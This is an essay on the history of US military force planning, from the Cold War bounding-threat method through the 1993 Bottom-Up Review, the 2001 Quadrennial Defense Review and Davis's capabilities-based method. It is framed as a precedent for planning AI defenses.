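# Threat-based and capabilities-based military planning as a precedent for AI defense

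## Planning against a named enemy, 1961–2000

Threat-based planning and capabilities-based planning are two ways for a defense ministry to decide what armed forces to build. In threat-based planning, the ministry picks one or a few enemies, imagines specific wars against them, and buys the forces it would need to win. In capabilities-based planning, it looks for abilities that would be useful against many opponents, including ones it cannot yet name, and chooses among them within a limited budget. For the four decades before 2001, the US Department of Defense planned mainly against named enemies, first the Soviet Union during the Cold War and then Iraq and North Korea. In 2001 it announced that it would move to capabilities-based planning.

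The choice of planning method matters because weapons take years to build, and nobody knows at the start which enemy they will face. In 1993 the Air Force's F-22 fighter was well into engineering development but still ten years from its planned entry into service. The Soviet Union, whose aircraft and missiles American designers had spent decades trying to beat, no longer existed. In *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, Secretary of Defense Les Aspin (1993) conceded that threats ten to twenty years ahead were hard to predict. People preparing defenses against AI threats face the same problem, because they must build safeguards now against models that don't exist yet and attackers nobody has identified. A law, a screening system or a hardened network can also take longer to put in place than a developer takes to release its next model.

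### The terms

Force planning means deciding how large the armed forces should be and what units and equipment they should have. Planners usually begin with an imagined conflict, called a scenario, and work out what it would take to win. Once officials approve the answer, it becomes a requirement, a statement of what a force or weapon must be able to do. This procedure seems so natural that few people have examined it closely. Michael Fitzsimmons's publishers at the Army War College introduced his monograph on scenario planning in the Pentagon by calling the subject "important but underexamined".

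A point scenario is a single imagined war with the details fixed. Paul K. Davis, an analyst at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, sketched a typical one in 2002 in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*: Iraq threatens Kuwait, mobilizes and invades, and US forces deploy and engage. During that war, North Korea prepares and launches its own invasion, and the United States has to reinforce a second theater. The planner fixes the enemies, the warning time, the days on which deployment and fighting begin, and the list of units on each side, even though changing any of these would change the required force.

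A bounding threat is an enemy so demanding that planners assume a force able to defeat it can also handle every lesser threat. This assumption lets them plan against that enemy alone.

Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide abilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within an economic framework that forces choices. Without the economic framework, the definition would justify preparing for anything that might conceivably happen, which Davis explicitly rules out.

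He also thinks the usual opposition between threats and capabilities is misleading if taken literally, because planners of every school worry about threats. Nobody, he points out, seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year, roughly the US defense budget when he wrote, to insure against the abstract possibility of some threat somewhere. He objects to depending on one bounding threat expressed in one or two point scenarios, which is what "threat-based planning" means in most of the American debate.

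### The Soviet Union as a bounding threat

Davis traces the bounding-threat method to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, and says it lasted nearly four decades. The Pentagon described in detail one or two wars against its most dangerous enemy and treated the forces needed for those wars as the requirement. It then relied on those forces for everything else. Planners always weighed other considerations too, but generations of them learned the bounding threat as a core idea.

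He calls the method "a trick, a shortcut", partly as praise. The secretaries who used it understood that presidents would send the forces to places quite unlike those in the scenarios. They could accept the simplification because the Soviet Union challenged the United States all over the world, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force built to meet it had to contain a bit of almost everything. Planners could therefore get a versatile force without thinking through many different wars. Planning against an enemy with only a land army, however large, would have prepared the United States only for land wars.

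In Davis's account, the Soviet Union was also a fairly predictable opponent. It was averse to risk, the United States probably understood its war plans reasonably well, and American planners could expect some warning and capable allies. This made it less risky to plan for a war specified in detail, since the details were unlikely to be far off.

Davis's view that the shortcut served "reasonably well" is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement. Aspin's report contains one piece of evidence for it. Most of the bases and facilities that the United States and its partners used in the 1991 war to expel Iraq from Kuwait dated from the 1980s, when planners expected a Soviet invasion of the region through Iran. Aspin concluded more generally that the United States mostly deters the wars it plans for and fights the ones it does not anticipate. One favorable case cannot establish that, but it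 shows that forces built for one enemy can be useful against another when the place and the type of fighting are similar.

### General capabilities before the name

Planning for general capabilities began before 2001. Davis thanks the many analysts who had done it for years "without necessarily knowing that it had a name", and his clearest example is transport.

The Pentagon measures its capacity to move forces in millions of ton-miles per day, where one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile. According to Aspin's report, the United States flew in an average of more than 2,400 tons of material a day in the months around the 1991 Gulf War. Over a route of, say, 7,000 miles, that is about 17 million ton-miles a day. The same capacity could carry roughly twice the load half as far, for a war against a different enemy. The figure doesn't specify an opponent, and mobility planners never assumed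 they could know where the aircraft and ships would go.

They still used scenarios, because a general wish for more transport doesn't establish how much is enough. They used worst-case wars to decide how much capacity was needed, then set goals in ton-miles and held programs to them. Davis says the professionals in this field did not tune the fleet to the scenarios. A capability that everyone needs can lose out in a budget when no organization is responsible for it. Davis adds that the Secretary's office had to push for transport because funding it was never a natural priority for the organizations concerned.

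The 1979 study *Capabilities for Limited Contingencies in the Persian Gulf*, often called the Wolfowitz report, applied similar reasoning to combat forces. The National Security Council under Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had concluded that US planning had a gap in the Persian Gulf. The resulting study estimated how much force the United States could get there over time. Light units would arrive in the first days, Marine brigades within about ten days, and heavier forces by sea in a month to six weeks.

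That curve of forces against time led the Pentagon to acquire prepositioning ships, which wait at sea loaded with equipment, and to size them for new Marine brigades with some armored vehicles. The Pentagon later added fast cargo ships, spare parts to keep transport aircraft flying, and Army equipment stored afloat, while diplomats sought access to bases in the region. The study also led to a Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, which grew into today's Central Command. From the outset, planners stressed that the Marine brigades could go anywhere in the world.

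Davis was the study's lead author, so his favorable account comes from an interested party, but he is candid about what happened to it afterwards. He and his colleagues treated scenarios with what he calls "explicit disdain", as nothing more than concrete examples. They still needed a specific war for briefings, and in 1979 they used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, they switched to a defense of Iran, and much of the later work fixed on Iran until Dick Cheney, as Secretary of Defense, turned attention back to Iraq. When Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990, the ships and brigades were useful even though planners had moved away from the original example.

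Other cases fell between the two methods. In the 1970s analysts found that NATO lacked reserves to reinforce its front line against the Warsaw Pact, and the Secretary of Defense adopted a goal of having ten US divisions ready to fight in Europe ten days after mobilization. This goal was set with a named enemy in mind, but it was a general measure that did not specify where the attack would come. For nuclear forces, a 1967 study called Strat-X chose to measure the number of warheads that would reach their targets after breakdowns, enemy attack and enemy defenses, because that number was useful across many different hypothetical wars. The Pentagon measured naval presence by the share of the year an aircraft carrier would be on station in a region, regardless of what it might have to do there. The Cold War Pentagon therefore planned for general capabilities in particular fields while using the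 bounding threat to set the size of the whole force.

### Two named wars

With the Soviet Union gone, the United States needed a new way to justify the overall size of its force. In 1990 Colin Powell, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had suggested planning against generic wars, which Davis labels MTW-East and MTW-West (MTW stands for major theater war). As the labels suggest, these wars had a scale and a direction but no named enemy.

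Aspin rejected the generic versions as too abstract. Davis reports this in a note without elaborating, but his monograph offers a possible reason. He writes that serious planning needs concrete detail, and that people produce better ideas when the war they are planning for is real or plainly resembles a real one. Aspin also had a budget to defend. According to a chapter from the National Defense University's NDU Press, force planning constructs, the official statements of how many operations of what kind US forces must handle at once, serve partly to explain the force when the Pentagon asks the public for money. A request for ten Army divisions is easier to explain by citing Iraq and North Korea than by citing a generic East and West.

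Aspin's Bottom-Up Review, which he ordered in March 1993 and published that October, named Iraq and North Korea as potential enemies. It began from a profile of a regional aggressor with 400,000 to 750,000 people under arms, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks, 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft and up to 1,000 Scud-class missiles. It then concentrated on two scenarios, an attack by a rearmed Iraq on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and an attack by North Korea on South Korea. In both, a heavily armored force invades an outnumbered neighbor at short notice while most US forces are still at home. American units rush in to help halt the invasion, build up strength while wearing the enemy down, counterattack, and leave a smaller force behind to keep the peace.

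The review concluded from this that one such war would require four to five Army divisions, four to five Marine brigades, ten Air Force fighter wings, 100 heavy bombers, four to five aircraft carriers with their escorts, and special operations forces. Aspin called this force a building block. He wanted enough forces to win two "nearly simultaneous" wars, so the planners doubled the building block for most of the force.

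He gave two reasons. If one war absorbed nearly all US forces, a second aggressor might see an opening, so a one-war force would make a second war more likely. A force large enough for two wars would also be a hedge against a future enemy or coalition that turned out stronger than expected. The hedge had little to do with Iraq or North Korea in particular, and is close to the argument that advocates of capabilities-based planning later made.

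The review compared four forces before settling on the third in the table.

| Aim | Active Army divisions | Aircraft carriers | Air Force fighter wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win one regional war | 8 | 8 | 10 active, 6 reserve |
| Win one, hold in a second | 10 | 10 | 13 active, 7 reserve |
| Win two nearly at once (chosen) | 10 | 11, plus 1 reserve | 13 active, 7 reserve |
| Win two and run a smaller operation | 12 | 12 | 14 active, 10 reserve |

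The chosen force closely matched the doubled building block. The plan had exactly twice the ten fighter wings, but only by counting seven reserve wings. Doubling the Army requirement gives eight to ten divisions, and the plan had ten on active duty. Aspin noted that a president might want to send two extra divisions to a war that went badly, which would leave the active Army short for a second war. The plan had up to 184 bombers instead of the doubled figure of 200, and the planners expected some scarce aircraft to fight in one war and then move to the other. Carriers were the exception, because their number also reflected the wish to keep ships on station around the world in peacetime.

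Moving from "hold" to "win" in the second war added no active Army divisions or fighter wings. It added a carrier and a reserve carrier, and it replaced six division-equivalents of Army reserves with fifteen reserve brigades at higher readiness. Aspin otherwise relied on more equipment stored near the likely battlefields, more transport, and better anti-tank munitions. Politics helps explain why the forces differed so little when the goals differed so much. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first analysis had pointed to a larger force than President Clinton's budget would cover. Aspin's team responded with the cheaper plan that became known as "Win-Hold-Win". When critics attacked it, Aspin announced the two-war standard instead.

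### How two examples became the standard

Aspin wrote that his two war scenarios were yardsticks for judging US forces "in gross terms", not predictions. One figure in his report included an unnamed "Country X" alongside Iraq and North Korea. Davis acknowledges these cautions but says that people quickly read the two wars as a new bounding threat.

The Pentagon's use of the review pushed them towards that reading. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, described the review in its *Bottom-Up Review* (1995) as the basis for the department's planning, programming and budgeting for the foreseeable future. Once budgets depended on the two wars, every military service had a reason to show that its units were needed for them. Davis reports that during the 1990s planners assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces in the scenarios than seemed likely to exist.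 If planners have to enlarge the enemy to make a scenario fit the force, they can no longer use that scenario to work out how large the force should be.

The two wars also lacked the breadth of the Soviet threat. Both were land invasions across a border, and both resembled the war the United States had just won. Davis argues that the main difficulty in defending Kuwait or South Korea was having the right forces in place or getting them there fast, which is little guide to how large the whole military should be. Its size depended more on the variety of American commitments around the world. Aspin assumed that forces bought for the two wars could also handle most smaller interventions, given some special training and equipment. Earlier planners had made the same assumption about forces built to fight the Soviet Union.

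Steven Metz, writing at the Army War College, classified the decade differently. In *American Strategy* (2000), he held that strategists in the early 1990s had already moved from mostly threat-based methods to capabilities-based ones, while also adopting the regional war as their yardstick. The Bottom-Up Review's language of building blocks and hedging against unforeseen dangers supports him. But Davis found that the blocks contained divisions, fighter wings and carrier groups, the same large units as before. Davis's reading is more convincing on what set the size of the force, because the totals come so directly from doubling the forces needed for one imagined kind of war.

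In 1997 the Pentagon had a chance to reconsider its planning in the first Quadrennial Defense Review, a review of strategy, forces and budget that Congress required every four years. The 1997 review revived the idea of using military activity in peacetime to shape the international environment, and by 2000 official strategy had three parts: shape, respond and prepare. But responding received the most money and effort, and the Pentagon kept the two-war yardstick, now calling the wars "major theater wars" instead of "major regional conflicts". Metz called the 1997 review budget driven and reported that by 2000 nearly all analysts agreed its budget forecasts were unrealistic.

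Michèle Flournoy, who had worked on the 1997 review, cited an estimated gap of $30 billion to $50 billion a year between the strategy and the money available for it (Flournoy 2001, *QDR 2001*). She noted that the gap had persisted through five major defense reviews since 1990 and had recently widened. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) later reviewed the first four QDRs and found that each had added missions to the regional-war scenarios instead of starting from a fresh set. The services used the longer list to justify programs they already had. In CSBA's view, actual operations and budget cuts changed US forces more than any planning standard did. If so, the two-war standard did less good and less harm than the arguments about it implied.

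### The argument over the two-war standard

The standard had merits. It could be stated in one sentence, anyone could ask whether the forces existed to meet it, and allies and members of Congress could follow the strategic argument behind it. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspin Sketches ‘Two-Conflict’ Battle Strategy* quoted Aspin telling an international audience that he did not want a second aggressor "to be tempted to launch an attack" because US forces were busy elsewhere. His report added that a one-war force would oblige the United States to scale back or end some of its defense treaties. Few members of Congress were likely to want to vote for that, and a generic requirement would have made that consequence harder to see.

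Because the standard was concrete, opponents could check the force against it, and some concluded that the force was too small. Representative Ike Skelton, a Missouri Democrat, said the plan flunked "simple, third-grade arithmetic" and doubted that the force could respond quickly even to one major war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bottom-Down Review*. The Heritage Foundation's *Thumbs Down to the Bottom-Up Review* also concluded that Aspin had overstated what his force could do. GAO's auditors asked narrower and probably more damaging questions about whether units busy with other operations could move to a major war in time, whether there were enough transport and Army support troops, and whether the National Guard brigades would be ready to deploy. Aspin's case for a second victory depended on several of those points. Ten years later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The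 Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003) blamed the order of events, since Aspin had announced his budget cut before anyone calculated its effect on the force.

Other critics thought the standard kept the military too large, or at least too geared to past wars. David Isenberg of the libertarian Cato Institute called the two-war standard a throwback to the Cold War, when the Pentagon worried about fighting two and a half full-scale wars in Europe and Asia. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported his view alongside that of Dov Zakheim, an analyst at Systems Planning Corporation, who doubted that the 1991 Gulf War would ever be repeated and expected several small conflicts at once, like those then under way in Haiti and Rwanda. A Cato publication argued that the review preserved the status quo while most of its critics in Congress wanted to spend even more.

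Zakheim's objection is the most serious one for the method itself, because it concerns the kind of war rather than the number of divisions. Aspin's own report supports part of it. He wrote that US forces were more likely to be in operations short of intense warfare, such as peacekeeping, than in a major regional war. He set aside a notional 50,000 people for one large intervention, drawn mostly from the forces meant for the two wars, and accepted that the United States could not mount a sizable intervention while fighting both. The standard therefore measured readiness for the most demanding operations and gave much less guidance about the most frequent ones. By August 1998, the U.S. Army's summary, *The Bottom-up Review*, described the review as an acceptable interim framework that was near the end of its useful life and too focused on leftovers of the Cold War in Korea and the Persian Gulf.

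*The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018), a RAND study of the whole series of post–Cold War reviews, treats them as political documents as much as analytical ones. On that reading, the standard's survival is not surprising. A weak standard that everyone understands can last a long time if its rivals are harder to explain.

In September 2000, Metz doubted that the two-war yardstick would survive the next review, due in 2001, but could not say what should replace it. He also saw a difficulty in ending planning around particular enemies altogether. Some analysts had already begun to ask whether the Pentagon should go back to sizing its forces against existing threats, and he expected Congress, the press and the public to push for a closer match between forces and threats. He warned that the services would find little sympathy for programs aimed at a hypothetical "near peer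 competitor" while there were few signs of one emerging.

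## The 2001 review and the move from enemies to capabilities

Donald Rumsfeld became Secretary of Defense in January 2001, with the next Quadrennial Defense Review due in September, so he had to decide whether to keep or replace the two-war standard. On June 21, Rumsfeld (2001) told senators in *Prepared Testimony of U.S. Secretary of Defense Donald H. Rumsfeld* that the country could not know precisely who would threaten it in the coming decades. He cited surprises from his own lifetime. In the mid-1930s, defense planners assumed there would be no war for ten years. In the early 1960s, few people were thinking about Vietnam, and in the mid-1970s, Iran was a key American ally. Nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's Senate confirmation hearing for Secretary of Defense in March 1989.

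Rumsfeld found five faults in U.S. defense under the two-war standard. Four concerned money and management: the forces were short of a division and of transport aircraft, the Pentagon had skimped on its people, it had invested too little in new technology, and it tolerated waste. A new planning method would not fix any of these by itself. Only the fifth fault was about the method. He said that preparing for two major wars kept planners focused on the near term and on dangers that were "familiar rather than likely". In the 1990s the United States had sent forces to Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo but had not fought two regional wars at once.

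Rumsfeld denied having scrapped the two-war standard. He proposed to keep threat-based planning for near-term dangers while turning "increasingly" to capabilities-based planning for the longer term. In the foreword to the finished review, he was less guarded and called the shift from threat-based to capabilities-based planning a central objective.

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) gives the argument in three steps:

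1. The United States cannot know with confidence which nation, group of nations or non-state actor will threaten it decades from now.
2. It can anticipate the means an adversary might use to coerce neighbors, keep American forces away or attack the United States directly.
3. It should therefore plan against those ways of fighting, and worry less about who the adversary will be or where the war will happen.

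### Forecasting the method without the enemy

Rumsfeld's history supports the first step well, but it counts against the second. His list of surprises included the atomic bomb and aircraft. Aircraft did not exist when the century began, yet they decided the Battle of Britain forty years later. In both cases people had failed to foresee how wars would be fought, which is what he now wanted planners to forecast.

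Rumsfeld's examples draw on two kinds of evidence. The first is American weakness. Open borders made it easy for terrorists to strike people "where they live and work", dependence on computer networks invited cyberattack, and the lack of missile defenses gave other countries a reason to build missiles. A planner can find such weaknesses by studying the United States, without predicting who will exploit them.

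Rumsfeld's other evidence was the spread of weapons. By his count, the number of countries with known nuclear weapons programs had risen from five in 1972 to twelve, and the number with ballistic missiles from nine to twenty-eight. These figures are evidence of what weapons future enemies could have. But intelligence agencies arrive at them by watching particular countries, and he soon turned to Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

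Neither kind of evidence is enough to determine how much defense to buy. Defending against a country with ten missiles requires different purchases than defending against a country with a thousand, so planners have to make some assumption about who is firing. They also have to do this for what the Pentagon called anti-access threats, which are weapons that keep American forces out of a region. The Department of Defense described missile salvos against ports and airfields, advanced air defenses, modern diesel submarines, anti-ship missiles and mines. Only a fairly rich state with a coastline could field all of these. Elsewhere in the document, the department warned that a competitor with "a formidable resource base" might emerge in Asia. It named no country, but very few fit the description. It also directed the Navy to increase its carrier presence in the Western Pacific.

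The department was also inconsistent about how much it could foresee. It wrote in its chapter on risk that the types of military capability adversaries would use "can be identified and understood". But it said in its survey of trends that the United States was unlikely to predict how quickly adversaries would acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or how competition in space and cyberspace would develop. It conceded that some means of attack "may be a surprise", as they had been on September 11. So the second step holds for broad kinds of attack but is much weaker for their timing, scale and details, which a planner needs to set a requirement.

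### Whose capabilities?

Officials used "capabilities" to mean both what adversaries might be able to do and what American forces should have, often without marking the change. In June 2001 an unnamed senior defense official said the Pentagon could forecast what adversaries would be able to do even if it could not forecast who they would be. He then said the United States should focus on "the capabilities we need" (Garamone 2001, *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*). The review's own definition also begins with what an adversary might do and ends with what American forces should have, including remote sensors and long-range precision weapons.

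Readers tended to pick one meaning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The QDR Goes to War* (2001) described the new strategy as being about dangerous capabilities, whoever possessed them. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) read it the same way but was much more hostile, calling the approach "intellectually lazy" because it excused planners from studying a real opponent. Senator Jean Carnahan of Missouri instead took the strategy to be about what the United States itself needed. In a statement printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR)* (2002), she wrote that the Pentagon would now design its forces around the country's "actual defense needs". She listed among those needs C-17 transport aircraft and more long-range bombers such as the B-2, which is based in her state.

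Planners who start from the adversary's capabilities can ask whether a proposed weapon would defeat a particular form of attack. If they start from American capabilities instead, almost any useful equipment qualifies, and they need a scenario and a budget to rule anything out. The department kept scenarios, asking planners to define military objectives in a variety of them and to look beyond the cross-border invasions that had dominated planning in the 1990s.

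### The new force planning construct

The review replaced the two-war standard with four tasks, and the Pentagon was to size its forces for all of them together.

| Task | Two-war standard | 2001 construct |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the United States | Not a basis for the size of the force | The highest priority, including air and missile defense and help for civil authorities after an attack |
| Deter attacks abroad | Counted mainly in the number of aircraft carriers | Forces suited to each of four regions: Europe, Northeast Asia, the East Asian coast, and the Middle East and Southwest Asia |
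| Fight major wars | Win two nearly at once, with Iraq and North Korea as the examples | Swiftly defeat attacks in any two theaters at overlapping times, and win decisively in one of them if the president chooses |
| Conduct smaller operations | Mostly use forces bought for the two wars | Plan forces for a limited number of them |

The department defined a decisive victory as the ability to occupy an enemy's territory or replace its government. In the other war, American forces would stop the attack and restore favorable conditions without going that far. This was close to Aspin's abandoned "Win-Hold-Win" plan, although the department insisted that it was not planning for fewer than two conflicts. It hoped that better forces stationed overseas could defeat an attack with only modest reinforcement, which would free units at home for other work. Senator Carl Levin, the Michigan Democrat who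 chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the Pentagon how this differed from the existing requirement to fight two wars nearly simultaneously. The difference was probably that the second war now had a less ambitious aim and the list of other duties was longer.

Counting the other duties was the clearest improvement on the old standard. In the 1990s the Pentagon had treated peacekeeping and similar deployments as temporary, and before the end of 1994 it did not collect figures across the services on how many people were deployed. Meanwhile, reserve duty had risen from eight million to twelve million days a year. The new construct at least took such operations into account in setting the size of the force, which met part of the objection that Dov Zakheim, by now the Pentagon's comptroller, had raised in 1994.

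The size of the force did not change. The senior official who spoke to Garamone in June had already expected a transformed military to be about the same size but configured differently. The review kept ten active Army divisions, twelve aircraft carriers, 88 fighter squadrons including reserves, and 112 bombers. The totals for active divisions and carriers match Aspin's from 1993.

The department tested this force against several combinations of scenarios and judged the risk to be moderate, though high in some combinations. General Henry Shelton, the departing Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed but called this an "initial assessment" that needed considerably more analysis. The department had taken the existing force as its baseline and checked it against the new tasks, instead of working out from those tasks what force the country needed. Starting from the tasks could have led to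 a force of the same size, particularly since a force built for two large wars is useful for many other things.

### Six goals and four risks

For the longer term the department relied on "transformation", its word for changing how the armed forces fight by means of new technology, organization and tactics. It set six operational goals:

- protect the American homeland, forces abroad and allies, and defeat nuclear, chemical, biological and similar weapons and the means of delivering them;
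- keep information systems working under attack, and conduct information operations against enemies;
- get forces into distant regions that an enemy is trying to close to them, and sustain them there, a goal the Pentagon would later tie openly to China;
- deny enemies any safe refuge, through constant surveillance and rapid precision strikes on fixed and moving targets;
- make space systems more capable and harder to destroy;
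- use information technology to connect the services and give their commanders a common picture of the battlefield.

Some of these goals address a particular danger, such as a missile with a chemical warhead. Others, such as the common picture of the battlefield, are things the United States would want no matter who the enemy was. The department did not say how much of each it needed or which weapons would provide it. It told the services to write "roadmaps" with timelines. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the report avoided specific systems such as the F-22 fighter and the Crusader artillery vehicle.

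The planned change was also smaller than the language suggests. Deputy Secretary Paul Wolfowitz testified that he would consider the force radically altered if 10 or 20 percent of its capability were transformed. In June, Rumsfeld had cited the German army of the Blitzkrieg, which he said was only 13 percent transformed. General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff, was comfortable with the result and said the report "talks a lot about what the Air Force does anyway".

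The department used the four kinds of risk to choose between present and future needs. Force management risk is the danger of wearing out people and equipment. Operational risk is the danger of failing in a near-term conflict. Future challenges risk is the danger of lacking the new weapons and methods that a later enemy will require, and institutional risk is the danger of using up resources and losing public support through waste and bad management.

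General Shelton's assessment shows how current operations and the replacement of aging weapons competed for money. The Pentagon was spending about $60 billion a year on buying equipment, and some estimates put the cost of sustaining the existing force and halting the aging of its weapons at $100 billion to $110 billion. Unless the services took the difference from current operations, which would raise near-term risk, the weapons would go on aging.

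Schrader, Lewis and Brown (2003) considered this framework a noteworthy advance in *Quadrennial Defense Review 2001*, an after-action study that RAND prepared for the Joint Staff. Earlier reviews had mostly treated risk as the chance of failure in military operations. The senior official in June wanted leaders to put all the risks on the table "so they can compete with one another". That required a common scale, and nobody had one for comparing an exhausted transport crew with a missing satellite. The department was still developing its measures when it published the review. Schrader and colleagues also warned that assessing risk is very subjective and that models would not supply "optimal" answers. The framework made it harder to overlook a kind of risk, but the Secretary still had to use judgment to weigh the risks against each other.

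### September 11

The report is dated September 30, 2001, the deadline Congress had set. That was nineteen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, so USNI News was wrong to say the report was released days before them. But most of the content predated the attacks. Rumsfeld wrote in the foreword that his department had "largely completed" the review and the report before September 11. Garamone (2001) reports in *Wolfowitz Tells Senate About QDR* that senior officials asked themselves on September 12 whether it made any sense to finish the document as it then stood.

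Officials did finish the review, but it contained less than they had planned. Wolfowitz told the Senate that they had left out projections of force cuts and management savings because, as Inside Defense reported, such figures seemed "essentially meaningless" after the September 11 attacks. In Schrader and colleagues' account, the outcome was already determined when the attacks cut the process short, so the attacks did not save the existing force from reductions. The official's expectation in June of a force about the same size supports their account.

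Rumsfeld wrote that the attacks showed the review had been right to emphasize homeland defense, surprise and "asymmetric" threats, meaning those that avoid American strengths and exploit American weaknesses. He had some basis for this, since terrorism was the first danger he had listed in June. *Quadrennial Review Shifts Transformation to High Gear* (Garamone, 2001) quotes a senior official as saying it was "not a surprise" for an enemy to attack in a way that conventional forces were not designed to stop.

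Yet "terrorism" is a very broad forecast. It did not specify hijacked airliners, or what to buy or change to stop them. Levin remarked that the report left unclear how the military would reorganize to prevent such attacks. There is also a logical difficulty, since any surprise can be cited in support of a strategy based on expecting surprise. The attacks were good evidence against relying on two familiar wars, but much weaker evidence that planners could forecast an unknown enemy's methods.

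According to the Claremont Review of Books' summary of his testimony, Wolfowitz warned against assuming that terrorism was now the predictable threat of the century, because the next challenge might be quite different, even a return to states invading their neighbors. He was applying the capabilities argument consistently, since the Pentagon would have gained little by replacing Iraq and North Korea with al-Qaeda as its model for planning.

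### Decisions deferred

The public paid little attention to the review, which appeared a week before the war in Afghanistan began. Brookings' *Rumsfeld's Defence Vision* called it "hardly the radical document many had expected", and Levin said it was "full of decisions deferred". Senator John Warner of Virginia, the committee's senior Republican, defended it. He argued that the country needed balanced forces that could adapt, because nobody could predict where, when or against whom it would fight, and he praised the review's focus on how adversaries would attack. He also thought the Pentagon had been right to leave the document flexible while it was still learning from September 11.

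Critics could also question whether the approach was new. The Project on Defense Alternatives listed capability-based planning and the emphasis on uncertainty among the themes that the Bush administration shared with the Clinton administration. Metz had similarly dated the change to the early 1990s.

The evidence favors Levin's complaint, and Schrader and colleagues explain how the deferral happened. The Joint Staff had begun preparing in 1999, but the services did not want to put their units at risk. They took the slogan "strategy driven" to mean that nobody could seriously consider cutting forces. Rumsfeld bypassed this work and set up his own study groups while many of his senior appointees were still awaiting confirmation.

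When the formal review restarted in early summer, eight panels had only a few months to prepare options. The eighth panel was supposed to combine the earlier decisions with information about resources but never did. So the process failed to force choices within a budget, which Davis insists capabilities-based planning must do.

Schrader and colleagues add that much of the exercise was meant to build consensus for more defense spending. The Department of Defense noted that the country was spending 2.9 percent of its gross domestic product on defense in 2001, against an average of 8 percent over the previous sixty years, and warned that governments tend to cut such spending when they see no clear threat. In his foreword, Rumsfeld declared that the nation could afford what it needed. Asked about the missing decisions, Wolfowitz said that changes to programs and spending would begin to appear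 in the budget request for fiscal 2003.

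## How planning by capabilities is meant to work

The 2001 review set six goals for the Pentagon but gave no procedure for turning them into purchases. Paul Davis proposed one the following year, in the monograph he prepared for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Davis's procedure has five steps:

1. List many plausible wars and operations.
2. Derive from the list a few demanding missions that matter in many of them.
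3. Break each mission into the parts that must all work for it to succeed.
4. Test alternative forces and weapons for the mission across a wide range of circumstances.
5. Choose among the alternatives within a budget.

This was one analyst's proposal, and the Pentagon had no settled method. Three years later, the National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) found no official government definition of capabilities-based planning, so it used Davis's.

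### The red herring

Davis calls the usual contrast between capabilities-based and threat-based planning a red herring, because he objects to point scenarios, not to studying threats. Planners who depend on one or two such scenarios develop "a fixation on particular enemies, particular wars, and particular assumptions about those wars". The National Research Council committee also blamed point scenarios more than the use of threats, but it drew heavily on Davis, so its agreement is not independent support.

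Rumsfeld had described the change differently, as a move from asking who might attack to asking how. Davis still considers who might attack, and his list of possible wars includes ones involving Iraq, North Korea, China and Russia. He objects to planners who settle on a single version of each war and treat its details as known. The 2001 review asked planners to forecast methods of attack without an attacker in mind. Davis's approach avoids that difficulty because a planner can start with a known enemy and then vary whatever is uncertain about it.

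Davis's best argument is that a point scenario is rarely the worst case its users take it for. An enemy needs time to assemble a huge army, and the preparations give the United States warning. In a familiar place, the United States also has stocked bases and good ports. Planners who test their forces only in such wars don't learn how those forces would perform without the warning or the bases. A smaller enemy attacking by surprise could be harder to stop. Davis calls it "one of the great ironies" that people accused the Pentagon of worst-case planning when its scenarios made "very optimistic assumptions" about some of the things that mattered most.

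The base case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Hit, Win* mixes severe and lenient assumptions in this way. An invading army advances about 70 kilometers a day, and each unit keeps going until it has lost about 70 percent of its armored vehicles, which the analysts describe as deliberately conservative. They also assume that the enemy has chemical, biological or nuclear weapons but doesn't use them, although they don't rule out such use. A force that can defeat this enemy may still fail against one that gives up after fewer losses but is willing to use gas on an airfield.

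Davis concedes that concrete scenarios sharpen thinking, but he thinks the harm outweighed this benefit at the Pentagon, which began to treat its examples as the wars it would actually fight. He proposes using named wars to get people thinking and then varying the details. This takes discipline. Davis and his colleagues meant their Persian Gulf scenarios only as examples, but planners came to fixate on defending Iran.

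### From a list of wars to a few missions

The first step is easy. Davis lists fifteen illustrative scenarios for forces sent abroad, and says that homeland defense, space and control of the seas would need their own lists. Some of his scenarios name the parties, such as China attacking Taiwan or Russia invading the Baltic states. Others are generic, which avoids labeling a country as an enemy. One of these is an invasion to regain territory that a friendly nation has lost.

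He considers this list "not very useful analytically" except for broadening the imagination, because each entry is only a name. War with Iraq could come after a month's warning or none, with Saudi bases open or closed. Davis sorts such details into six categories:

- the political setting, including allies and warning;
- each side's objectives and strategy;
- the size and type of the forces;
- how well those forces actually fight, given their training and morale;
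- terrain and weather;
- the remaining assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army moves.

The definition of success could be a seventh category, since stopping an invader eventually is much easier than stopping him early. Davis calls the full set of combinations a scenario space, and a point scenario is one point in it.

Planners who work through these categories often find that which war they plan for matters less than its details. For example, the outcome of a war in either Korea or the Persian Gulf would have depended heavily on what American forces could do in the first days. Many in the 1990s nonetheless assumed that these two wars covered enough variety because they were in different regions.

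In the second step, planners look for missions that recur across the list. They don't need to find them all, because the Secretary of Defense should concentrate on difficult missions that the services are unlikely to prepare for unprompted. It would be silly, Davis writes, for the Secretary to spend time urging the Air Force to seek control of the air, which it will do anyway. Davis calls the difficult missions operational challenges and suggests seven, including halting an invading army immediately, destroying mobile missile launchers, and attacking early without a long buildup. RAND had recommended early in 1998 that the Secretary set such challenges, and gave the quick halt as an example.

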